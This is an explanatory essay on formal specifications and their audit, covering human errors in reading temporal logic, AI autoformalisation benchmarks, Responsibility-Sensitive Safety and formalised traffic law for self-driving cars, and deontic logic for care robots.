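An extension of Alpöge's result shows how easily checking can fall back on people. On 29 November a group called Axiom Math announced a version for a wider class of zeta functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the code compiles but relies on three extra axioms, which stand for theorems in the existing literature. Someone still has to compare each axiom with the published theorem. If an axiom is even slightly stronger than its theorem, the whole extension may be unsupported without any kernel detecting the problem.

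### People who approve faulty specifications

The Riemann hypothesis had been famous for 167 years when experts inspected its formal statement, but a specification for a robot may be new to everyone who reads it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can judge such specifications when they are written in signal temporal logic, which describes how measurements, such as a robot's position, must behave over time.

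The 62 participants included members of the public and formal-methods researchers. Each saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who did not move. For each situation, participants read a specification for blue's plans and decided whether every plan that met it would win. If not, they said whether the specification allowed blue to lose or no plan could meet it.

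On average they were right 45 percent of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50 percent.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a specification requires blue to reach the flag eventually and always avoid the red players. A reader might picture a blue player running to the flag and back, and approve it. But a player who reaches the flag and stays there also meets the specification, and blue doesn't win. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan instead of considering every plan the specification allowed. Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually approved ones that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake.

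Neither translating the formulas into English nor drawing them as decision trees significantly improved accuracy, even though participants preferred the English. So unfamiliar symbols can't have been the only problem. People who knew formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

The experiment probably makes reviewers look worse than they would be at work. The task was new to everyone, participants had no tools to help them, and a wrong answer cost them less than a dollar. On the other hand, the specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, far fewer than specifications for most real robots would need.

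In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether active practice, with or without feedback, would improve people's performance on this kind of task. Accuracy averaged 65 percent, and neither kind of practice made a significant difference compared with no practice.

### A light that never comes on

People also misread individual formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied linear temporal logic, which describes a sequence of states, such as which lights on a panel are on at each moment. In the main surveys, they questioned 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud.

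One formula required the red light, each time it was on, to turn off for exactly one state and then turn back on. Several participants thought this meant the light blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula, because the requirement applies only when the light is on. This misreading could be serious for a warning light, because the reader would approve a specification that allows the light to stay off.

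The students misread 23 to 24 percent of the formulas they translated into English, and the researchers misread 15 percent. Both groups did much worse when they had to write a formula for an English sentence. The students got 47 percent wrong and the researchers 28 percent.

For example, participants had to write a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state. Some wrote one meaning that at some point the light is on and is then off forever. This allows the light to go on and off several times first, because "at some point" can refer to the last time it is on. People who wrote this formula seem to have assumed that it referred to the first time. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

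These results support letting AI write the formulas while people read them, because people make fewer errors reading formulas than writing them. But an auditor has to notice what a formula leaves out as well as paraphrase it correctly. For example, a reviewer may correctly understand that blue must reach the flag but fail to notice that nothing requires blue to bring it home.

### Where verified systems went wrong

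Someone who reads the specification correctly can still miss errors elsewhere in the trusted base. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network, and found 16 bugs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017).

None of the bugs was in the verified protocols. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. The other eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified programs to the operating system and the network. In one system, for instance, the proof assumed that no message would arrive twice, but the connecting code used a network protocol that can deliver duplicates.

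This is good evidence for the proofs, but it also shows that a reviewer who read only the specifications would have missed most of the bugs. The audit should also cover the assumptions about the network, which can be harder to judge than the specification because the reviewer has to know how the network behaves as well as what the formula means.

### Specifications written by AI

Autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates ordinary language into formal statements, saves people from writing specifications. The amount of reviewing left for them depends on how often the AI gets the specifications wrong.

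*VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) tested AI models on 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model wrote an adequate specification only about half the time. A specification counted as adequate if it accepted correct outputs and rejected incorrect ones in test cases, which can miss faults. Newer models are likely to do better.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. For each of its 161 tasks, a person has written a specification. The AI must write its own without seeing that one, then prove that the two are equivalent. This catches differences that tests might miss, but it works only if someone has already written a correct specification, which a company asking AI to formalise a new requirement does not have.

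Human-written statements can be unreliable too, even in mathematics. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined the 488 competition problems in miniF2F, the test whose rising scores had encouraged Ammann, and found that the formal and English versions differed for more than half of them. Some formal versions were just simplified, but the differences had a large effect on scores.

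"miniF2F-Lean Revisited" tested AI on translating math problems from English into formal statements and then proving them. Published success rates were 97 percent for translation and 69 percent for proof, which would suggest about 67 percent for both together. The best combination tested reached only 36 percent when its proofs had to match the original English. After the benchmark's statements were corrected, the best score rose to 70 percent.

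Mistakes in a specification can be hard to see. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and the equation x − 5 = 0 has six solutions, from 0 to 5. A reviewer who reads the minus sign as in school algebra will expect only one.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis could have contained a similar mistake, but it was more trustworthy because it was famous and many experts had a reason to inspect it. Far fewer people would have looked closely at any one of 488 competition problems.

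### Helping people find the mistakes

The simplest remedy is to restate a formula in English, but this did not raise accuracy in the capture-the-flag experiment. It can also hide a problem, because English is ambiguous. "The light is on until someone presses the button" leaves open whether anyone ever has to press it, but the standard "until" of temporal logic requires that someone does. Half of the 57 students in the study by Greenman and colleagues got this wrong when reading formulas. A translation helps in such cases only if it states the requirement explicitly.

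Concrete examples should help more. A program could show the reviewer a plan in which a blue player reaches the flag and stays there. The reviewer would then have to decide whether that one plan is acceptable, instead of imagining all of them. But the program must choose a revealing example. It can't search directly for losing plans unless someone has formalised what losing means, and a team that had done that could add the definition to the specification. Without such a definition, the program might look for plans that do as little as possible, since these often expose a missing requirement.

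Greenman and colleagues suggest that participants might have avoided the blinking-light mistake if the study had also asked them for one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that does not. But the researchers warn that running a program against its specification may not reveal a misunderstanding. If the same person wrote both, they may contain the same mistake, and then no counterexample will appear.

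Siu and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to ask people which of several specifications is valid instead of whether a particular one is. This might reduce their tendency to approve whatever they see. Software can make the comparison easier by finding a case that one specification allows and another forbids. For the light that should be on exactly once, a faulty formula allows the sequence on, off, on and then off forever, while a correct one forbids it. Most people can tell immediately that this sequence breaks the rule.

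Two AI systems could write the rival versions independently, although they might share a misunderstanding. Siu and colleagues did not test their proposals on people, and ARIA's review tools are still in development.

Mathematicians can also prove consequences that avoid the doubtful definitions. Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by less than √x · ln(x) / 8π for every x of at least 2,657. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The difference of about 130 is well below the limit of about 550.

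A few such numbers cannot confirm the hypothesis. The consequence is useful because it refers to primes and a standard estimate, not to the zeta function. If someone derives it formally from Alpöge's theorem, a mistake in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function cannot make the result meaningless. Root.cz reports that people have already machine-checked some consequences for the distribution of primes, and Sutherland tested whether the theorem implied other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

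Another way to check a specification is to look at special cases. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* contains a formal statement of the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. In the simplest case it becomes the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, as it should. Checking that case would reveal many errors in the general statement, but not an error that affects only the other cases.

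### When the specification is the easier thing to audit

Longer specifications are harder to check because each clause can interact with the others. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of length or nesting, but they tested only short specifications, and mistakes tended to be slightly more common on the more complex ones. Signal's specifications were far shorter than its proof but still took most of the team's effort.

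Short specifications are easier to audit only if readers understand the concepts in them. Experts agree on what a complex number is, and cryptographers agree on what forward secrecy means. People don't agree on what counts as treating a patient considerately, so a one-line rule about it could be harder to judge than a transcript of a conversation.

The definitions also have to stay the same long enough to make auditing them worthwhile. Suppose auditing a specification takes 40 hours and reviewing each output by hand takes one hour. If the specification is sound, auditing it saves time after 40 outputs. But if the rules change every month and each change requires a new audit, a company that produces ten outputs a month would spend less time reviewing the outputs. Mathlib's definitions are worth much more work because many people reuse them, and a mistake that one person overlooks may obstruct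 someone else's proof.

If only one output is needed, checking it directly may be easier than checking a specification. Anyone who knows the rules of capture the flag can look at a single route on the grid and see whether blue brings the flag home, whereas most participants struggled to judge a rule covering every possible route. But nobody could have checked the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof by hand.

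## Traffic rules for self-driving cars

In the capture-the-flag experiment, the red players never moved. A self-driving car shares the road with people who move and make mistakes. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a way to specify safe driving under these conditions.

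They wanted a proof because testing would take too long. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To support a claim that its car is a thousand times safer than a human driver, a company would need about a billion hours of test driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. If it then changed one line of the planning software, it would have to start the testing again.

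### From "never crash" to "never cause a crash"

No car can guarantee that it will never crash. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and it could avoid such situations only by not driving.

RSS therefore requires that a car never cause a crash. The idea comes from the duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

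- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users followed the formal versions of these rules, there would be no collisions. Real road users won't all follow them, so the results about a single car are more useful. For example, a car that follows the first rule will not run into the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than RSS assumes.

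### How far behind is safe

In the worst case that RSS allows, the front car suddenly brakes at a rate b_max. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may be accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min until it stops. If the rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f, the minimum gap is:

v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

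The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The table compares two values of b_min.

| Distance in metres | b_min = 4 m/s² | b_min = 8 m/s² |
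|---|---|---|
| Rear car, before it responds | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Rear car, while braking | 120.1 | 60.1 |
| Front car, while braking | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| **Minimum gap** | **79.1** | **19.1** |

The proof depends on when the cars are closest. If the rear car becomes faster than the front car, it stays faster until both stop, because it is assumed to brake no harder than the front car. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula covers both moments.

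This proof is valid for either value of b_min, so it can't be used to choose between them. If cars are five metres long and all keep the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,280 cars an hour with the gentler braking and about 4,490 with the harder. But the shorter gap is safe only if the rear car can brake at 8 m/s², which may not be possible on a wet road.

Choosing b_max, the hardest braking assumed of the front car, involves a similar trade-off. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops about 11 metres sooner, and a car following at 19 metres may hit it. Setting b_max to infinity would remove this risk, but every car would then have to treat the one ahead as if it were stationary. If the following car brakes gently, the minimum gap would grow to about 135 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they determine what drivers may assume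 about each other.

A proof can also depend on an easily overlooked assumption. The published proof assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max, though it also works if they are equal. Suppose a manufacturer fits better brakes and sets b_min to 10 m/s² while b_max stays at 8 m/s². The formula then gives a minimum gap of 7.05 metres. But in the worst case the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres in the first three seconds, so the cars collide while both are still moving.

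*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) noted that the existing proofs for RSS were on paper and that human errors were easy to imagine in proofs about more complex traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presented a machine-checked proof for motion along a lane. The proof used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous physical motion.

### People on foot

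RSS needs different assumptions about pedestrians. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a reaction time of half a second, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². With those figures, the person can move half a metre in any direction before stopping, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius.

Under RSS, a car with a green light at a crossing may assume that a pedestrian waiting on the pavement will stay there. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake. If there is no longer room and the car hits the pedestrian, the car is not responsible under RSS.

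Many people would expect more caution if the pedestrian were a small child chasing a ball. Engineers could set a lower speed for that case, but they would have to decide which children and which behaviour should trigger it.

Sometimes RSS assigns no blame for a crash. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following car may be unable to stop or swerve in time. It isn't responsible for the crash, because it was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from anything in front. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the collision.

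### A traffic law in temporal logic

RSS starts from a general legal idea, but a car must also obey the traffic laws of the country it is in. In 2020, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* noted that nobody had published a comprehensive set of formal traffic rules. The same year, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalized a selection of German motorway rules in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*.

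They first collected the relevant statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then wrote each rule in more exact ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it before anyone turned it into logic. Finally, they defined the basic terms, such as "in the same lane", and combined them into formulas.

One rule concerns the distance to the car in front. In ordinary language, it requires a car to keep far enough back to avoid a collision even if the vehicles ahead suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car must restore a safe distance within a fixed time, t_c. With shortened names, the formula is:

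G(same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,t_c](cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in)) ⇒ safe_distance)

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". O[0,t_c] means "at least once in the last t_c seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". A vehicle has just started cutting in if it is cutting in now but wasn't at the previous moment. The formula therefore requires a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle started cutting in during the last t_c seconds.

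The formula is slightly weaker than the original rule. If t_c is three seconds, the formula sets no minimum distance for that time, so a car could accelerate towards the vehicle that cut in and still comply by dropping back in time. A reader of the ordinary-language version would expect the car to start making room instead.

Other rules prevent the car from being safe but useless. Maierhofer and colleagues include one against driving slowly enough to hold up traffic, and another against stopping on the motorway without a reason such as congestion. The second rule forbids a car from stopping in an empty lane to avoid all risk, though a car that is never driven would satisfy both rules.

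They ran their formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. This is a useful test of a specification, since a formula that almost every ordinary driver breaks may be wrong. The test doesn't prove that any car will obey the rules.

### What happens to "due care"

Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic laws are usually vague because courts have to judge cases with little evidence. Self-driving cars record what happens around them, so exact rules are more practical for them, but someone still has to supply the detail that the laws leave out.

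German law forbids braking hard without good reason. The formal version of this rule permits braking in three cases: when the road ahead is clear and the braking stays below a threshold, when there is a vehicle ahead and the car doesn't brake much harder than that vehicle, and when the car is already too close to the vehicle in front. All other braking counts as unnecessary. The formula considers only vehicles, so a car that brakes hard for a deer on an otherwise empty road would seem to break the rule.

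Engineers could add deer, fallen trees and loose tyres to the formula's list of good reasons, but the list would never be complete. "Good reason" has open texture, meaning that its application to unforeseen cases is not settled in advance. A court can decide after the event that a deer was a good reason, but the formula's result depends on the list engineers wrote beforehand.

RSS similarly replaces "reasonable care" with response times, braking rates and speed limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the result "an interpretation" of the law and acknowledge that the norms of reasonable care change over time. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in deontic logic, as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. That makes the structure of the rules clearer, but a society still has to decide where to draw the line between assertive and aggressive driving.

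Courts may not accept the interpretation either. Hasuo suggests using RSS to decide who is liable for a crash, on the grounds that somebody must have broken one of its rules. But Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff point out in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that RSS has no legal basis, since it doesn't derive from any country's law. A manufacturer could therefore lose in court even if its car did everything RSS requires.

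### Junctions and other hard places

Following distance has the clearest theorem of any part of driving, but it addresses only some accidents. In the German statistics for 2019 that Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff cite, following too closely accounted for 16.1 percent of car accidents, mistakes about priority for 17.6 percent, and turning, reversing, U-turns and joining traffic for 18.9 percent. The last two groups happen mainly at junctions.

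One set of formal rules for junctions gives each traffic sign a priority number. A car going straight on along a priority road gets 5, a car at a give-way sign gets 2 and a car at a stop sign gets 1, and the car with the higher number goes first. This works well when the law gives a clear answer, but in some countries the law may not determine who goes first when cars arrive from every direction at once at a junction without signs.

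To keep the task manageable, the researchers assume that the car has a clear view of the junction, and they leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams and police officers directing traffic. A car could therefore obey every formula and still hit a cyclist. Rules for some of these cases can be written. RSS, for instance, covers pedestrians and blocked views, but it needs many more assumptions for them than for two cars in one lane.

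### Ranking rules that conflict

Even complete rules can conflict. Suppose a broken-down van blocks a self-driving car's lane, and the only way past crosses a solid line. A car that must always obey every rule may wait until somebody tows the van.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority. Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, so crossing a line by a metre can count as worse than crossing it by ten centimetres.

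Suppose the rulebook ranks avoiding injury first, staying on its side of the line second and arriving on time third, and a van is blocking the car's lane. If neither waiting nor passing would injure anyone, the car follows the second rule and waits. If arriving on time ranks above staying on its side of the line, the car passes. Under either ranking, it won't pass if an oncoming cyclist makes passing more dangerous than waiting, because avoiding injury comes first.

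The ranking doesn't allow trade-offs between rules. With the rule against crossing the line ranked second, the car would wait an hour to avoid crossing it by a centimetre. An engineer could add an exception for broken-down vehicles or long delays, but would then need to define those terms.

Engineers can also leave two rules in a rulebook unranked. This avoids falsely claiming that one matters more, but the rulebook may then not determine which of two outcomes is better. Censi and colleagues give engineers an exact way to state priorities, but the priorities themselves still have to come from law, ethics and local custom.

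### Whether the car saw the pedestrian

All these rules take the positions and speeds of nearby road users as given. The car gets them from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If the software misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow, the car may apply every rule correctly and still drive as if the road were empty.

RSS can allow for small measurement errors. If a sensor may misjudge distance by up to four metres, the car can keep a measured gap of 83 metres instead of 79. This kind of adjustment doesn't work for a missed pedestrian because the car has no measurement to correct, and nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in every possible camera image.

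One reply is that a safety specification for the whole car doesn't need such a definition. It can require the car to keep a safe distance from people, measured between positions on the road. After a crash, an investigator can check whether the car met this requirement without knowing how its software recognises people.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues judge sensors similarly, by how their errors affect driving. If a stationary vehicle is 150 metres ahead, a five-metre error in its position is only about 3 percent, but it could lead the software to place the vehicle on the roadside instead of in the car's lane. A car travelling at 30 metres per second would then fail to start braking when it should. A larger error in the position of a vehicle that poses no danger might not matter.

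This reply successfully answers the objection that safe driving can't be specified because perception can't. But it moves the difficulty to the proof, because engineers can't prove that the whole car meets the specification without a model of how often its sensors fail and in what circumstances.

RSS bounds the probability of these failures by having three separate sensing systems vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system has a probability of at most p per hour of missing a danger, and at most p per hour of raising a false alarm, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most 6·c·p². Here c measures how much the systems tend to fail together, and equals 1 if their failures are independent.

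With p at one in 100,000 and c at 1, the limit is 0.6 per billion hours, which meets the target of one per billion. Engineers could test each system for roughly 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole car for a billion. But suppose that when one system fails, there is a 1 percent chance that another fails in the same way. Then c is 1,000 and the limit rises to 600 per billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that cameras, radar and lidar fail for different reasons. This is plausible, but 100,000 hours of testing would provide little direct evidence about such rare joint failures.

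Perception may not always be the weakest part of a self-driving car. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) calculates the risk at junctions from assumed failure rates. In one set of calculations, decision errors contributed much more to the risk than perception errors, because the assumed failure rate for perception was low. The results therefore can't show how often real cars miss pedestrians.

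Hasuo recommends the two-controller arrangement that Ammann proposed for guaranteed safe AI. The baseline controller takes over from the advanced one when the car is about to break an RSS condition. Both controllers still depend on the sensors, and where nobody has written an RSS rule, the advanced controller drives without this safeguard.

### Use of the rules, and tests of their assumptions

RSS has influenced standards as well as research. Hasuo singles out the work on IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard for the assumptions in safety models for automated driving. Standardising these assumptions is sensible because two manufacturers could both prove their cars safe while assuming very different things about braking.

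Researchers are still developing Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to cars that hand some of their computing to outside services. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous situations for testing self-driving cars, calls RSS "widely adopted" but relaxes its safe distances to the physical limits, because the standard distances are deliberately cautious and would exclude many avoidable crashes as too dangerous to be useful tests. AI may also speed up the translation of traffic law. *TR2MTL*, a 2024 system cited in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), uses language models to write traffic rules in temporal logic.

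The assumptions about other drivers are easier to test than many parts of a world model. A car can record each time the vehicle ahead brakes harder than b_max, and a regulator could collect these records from a whole fleet. Researchers have already used recordings of ordinary driving to choose RSS parameters. Hasuo quotes values from one such study. They match the example above except for a shorter response time of 0.3 seconds, which reduces the gap from 79 metres to about 70.

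*SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how nearby vehicles will move, estimates their braking limits from their past motion. This may improve its predictions, since drivers and roads differ, but it would be a risky basis for a guarantee. Ordinary driving contains few emergencies, and a driver who has braked only gently may still be able to brake hard. If a car inferred from calm traffic a b_max of 4 m/s² for the car ahead, and could itself brake at 4 m/s², the formula would give a gap of about 23 metres. The cars would then crash if the one ahead made an emergency stop at 8 m/s².

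## Duties and exceptions for care robots, written in deontic logic

A robot that looks after someone at home has to deal with consent, privacy and the duty to help. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, can state such norms exactly enough for a program to reason with them. But since 1963 logicians have struggled to make it handle ordinary rules about what people should do after they have done something wrong.

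### Ought, may and must not

Standard deontic logic adds one operator, O, to ordinary logic. OA means that A ought to be the case. A is forbidden if not-A is obligatory, and permitted if not-A is not obligatory. Logicians usually explain the operator with possible worlds, where OA is true if A is true in every acceptable world.

Three principles govern the operator:

- If it ought to be that A implies B, and A ought to be the case, then B ought to be the case.
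- If A ought to be the case, it is false that not-A ought to be the case.
- Anything that logic alone can prove ought to be the case.

The second principle means that obligations never conflict. It also means that whatever is obligatory is permitted.

This is a small part of moral vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) also lists "the least one can do" and acts beyond the call of duty, which standard deontic logic cannot express.

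### Acting only with proof of permission

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that a robot take only actions that can be proved permissible under an ethical code chosen by people. The robot must also do whatever the code makes obligatory, except in cases of ties or conflicts. They did not favor any ethical theory. A hospital could weigh consequences when setting painkiller doses and still ban mercy killing absolutely.

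People write the robot's code of conduct in English and translate it into a deontic logic. They add general facts, such as facts about time, and local ones, such as the hospital's floor plan. If automated reasoning can't settle whether an action is permissible, the robot stops and waits for people to decide.

Their example has two robots working overnight in an intensive care unit. The first could switch off a patient's life support so that her organs go to five people who will otherwise die. The second could save money by delaying another patient's expensive painkiller. In the best outcome, the life support stays on and the painkiller is given on time. The table shows four possible codes and whether each guarantees that outcome, assuming the robots meet their obligations.

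| Code | First robot | Second robot | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Must switch off life support | No rule | No |
| J* | Must switch off life support | Must delay the painkiller | No |
| O | No rule | Must not delay the painkiller | No |
| O* | Must not switch off life support | Must not delay the painkiller | Yes |

The proof for O* is easy because O* requires the two things that make up the best outcome. The result for O is more useful because the failed proof shows that O's only rule, though a good one, leaves the first robot free to kill a patient.

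Waiting for a person to decide can also cause harm. A robot can safely pause before switching off life support, but a patient in severe pain may suffer while the robot waits for an answer about her medicine.

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not cover situations in which someone has already done wrong. This is a deeper problem because, even if robots never fail in their duties, the people working with them will.

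### Chisholm's puzzle

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how hard such situations are to formalise. Suppose Jones's neighbours need help. Let g mean that he goes to help them and t that he tells them he is coming.

1. Jones ought to go. (Og)
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them. (O(g → t))
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. (¬g → O¬t)
4. He doesn't go. (¬g)

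These four lines could easily all be true. But by the first principle of the logic, lines 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. Lines 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. Under the second principle, he can't have both obligations, so the four lines contradict each other.

In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. A hospital robot whose code and facts included these four lines could therefore prove that it is permitted to switch off life support. A proof checker would accept the proof, so a safeguard that requires proof of permission would allow any action.

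The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why the quick fixes fail. One is to drop the principle that obligations never conflict. But Jones still has a duty to tell and a duty not to tell, and because anything follows from "he tells them and he doesn't", the remaining principles make everything obligatory.

Another is to rewrite line 2 in the form of line 3, as "if he goes, he ought to tell them" (g → Ot). This removes the contradiction but makes line 2 empty. In this logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the new line 2 follows from Jones staying at home. So does "if he goes, he ought to rob them". Rewriting line 3 in the form of line 2 similarly makes it follow from line 1. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) uses these failures as a classroom exercise.

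Rules about what to do after a duty is broken are common. People who break promises should apologise, and people who return library books late must pay a fine. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) cites an example from the EU's AI Act. If a body that assesses AI systems fails in its duties, the authority responsible for it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its status. A care robot that misses the eight o'clock tablets likewise needs a rule for whether to give them late, skip them or ask a nurse.

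### Repairs and what they cost

One repair is dyadic deontic logic, in which every obligation has a condition. O(B/A) means that B ought to be the case given A. Instead of dividing worlds into acceptable and unacceptable, the logic ranks them, and O(B/A) is true if B holds in the best worlds where A holds. For Jones, the ranking might be:

1. He tells his neighbours he is coming, and goes.
2. He goes without telling them.
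3. He stays at home and tells them nothing.
4. He tells them he is coming, and stays at home.

In the best world overall, he goes. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, and in the best world where he stays at home, he doesn't. All of Chisholm's sentences now hold without contradiction.

However, the logic no longer lets us derive a plain duty from a conditional one, even when the condition holds. If Jones ought not to tell them given that he stays at home, and he does stay at home, it doesn't follow that he ought not to tell them. A robot needs this inference because it has to act. But if the logic allowed it without restriction, and also allowed the duty to tell to be inferred from the duty to go, the contradiction would return. Van der Torre and Tan analyse related puzzles that also arise in dyadic logics.

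The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones restore the step by distinguishing ideal from actual obligations. Suppose you promise to help a friend and then decide not to. Ideally, you ought to keep the promise and have nothing to apologise for, but your actual obligation is to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action.

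The second objection is serious for a robot. Actual obligations depend on what is already fixed, including what the agent has decided. A robot that followed only its actual obligations could escape a duty to help by deciding not to help. Its designers would have to prevent the robot's own choices from counting as fixed facts.

The logic was also hard to get right. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) cites a 2017 paper about a conflict between some of the logic's conditions. It also cites a version of the logic that Carmo and Jones revised in 2022.

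In defeasible deontic logic, one rule can override another, and a ranking determines which one applies. A rule can also include a fallback duty for when the main one is broken. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses this logic to control a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The cube must stay out of the centre cell and must leave if it gets in, but a green sign overrides the ban.

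The fallback duty worked as intended, but the robot often broke the main one. It kept the cube out of the centre in about 11 percent of 400 runs without the rules and in 64.7 percent with them. The planner sometimes made mistakes in estimating the cube's position from camera images or predicting where a push would send it. A safety margin raised compliance to 88.7 percent. The rule was also ambiguous, because "in the cell" could mean that the cube's centre is inside or that any part of it is, and compliance differed greatly between such readings.

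Someone also has to rank the rules. New facts can overturn an earlier conclusion, so a proof that an action is permitted may stop being valid before the robot acts.

### "Unless" clauses for a care robot

SLEEC rules are a simpler notation for robots that work with people, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues published a method for deriving these rules from general principles with help from ethicists, lawyers and users. Sinem Getir Yaman and colleagues then developed a formal language for the rules and tools to check them.

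Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply the method to a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps its user cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. Three of its rules, in plain English, are:

1. When it is mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is busy, in which case remind them later.
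2. When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
3. When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not agree to it, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

In SLEEC rules, "then" introduces a duty and "then not" a prohibition, though there is no symbol for "ought". "Unless" clauses make both defeasible. If a rule has several of these clauses, the outermost one whose condition is true determines what happens.

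The third rule began as the principle of autonomy. No robot can measure autonomy, so the researchers used the person's agreement as a proxy and linked it to the robot's ability to ask a question and recognise the answer.

One tool translates the rules into an exact notation for events in time. A model checker, a program that explores every possible course of events in a model, then looks for pairs of rules that a robot can't always obey together. It found a conflict between the fire and fall rules. If someone falls at noon and refuses help, the robot must not call before 12:04, but if the smoke alarm then sounds at 12:01, the robot must call by 12:03.

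Calinescu and colleagues resolve this conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. If an alarm sounds after the fall, the robot then always has at least a minute in which it may call. But the change also weakens the person's refusal when there is no fire, because the rule stops forbidding the call after a minute. An exception for smoke alarms would have removed the conflict without this side effect. When the tool detects a conflict, people still have to decide how much a refusal should count.

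A second tool, which checks all the rules together, showed that the robot could never make the call for an unconscious person, because someone unconscious can't agree to anything. The revised rule bans the call only if the person is responsive and doesn't agree. The robot therefore needs a new way to tell whether someone is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

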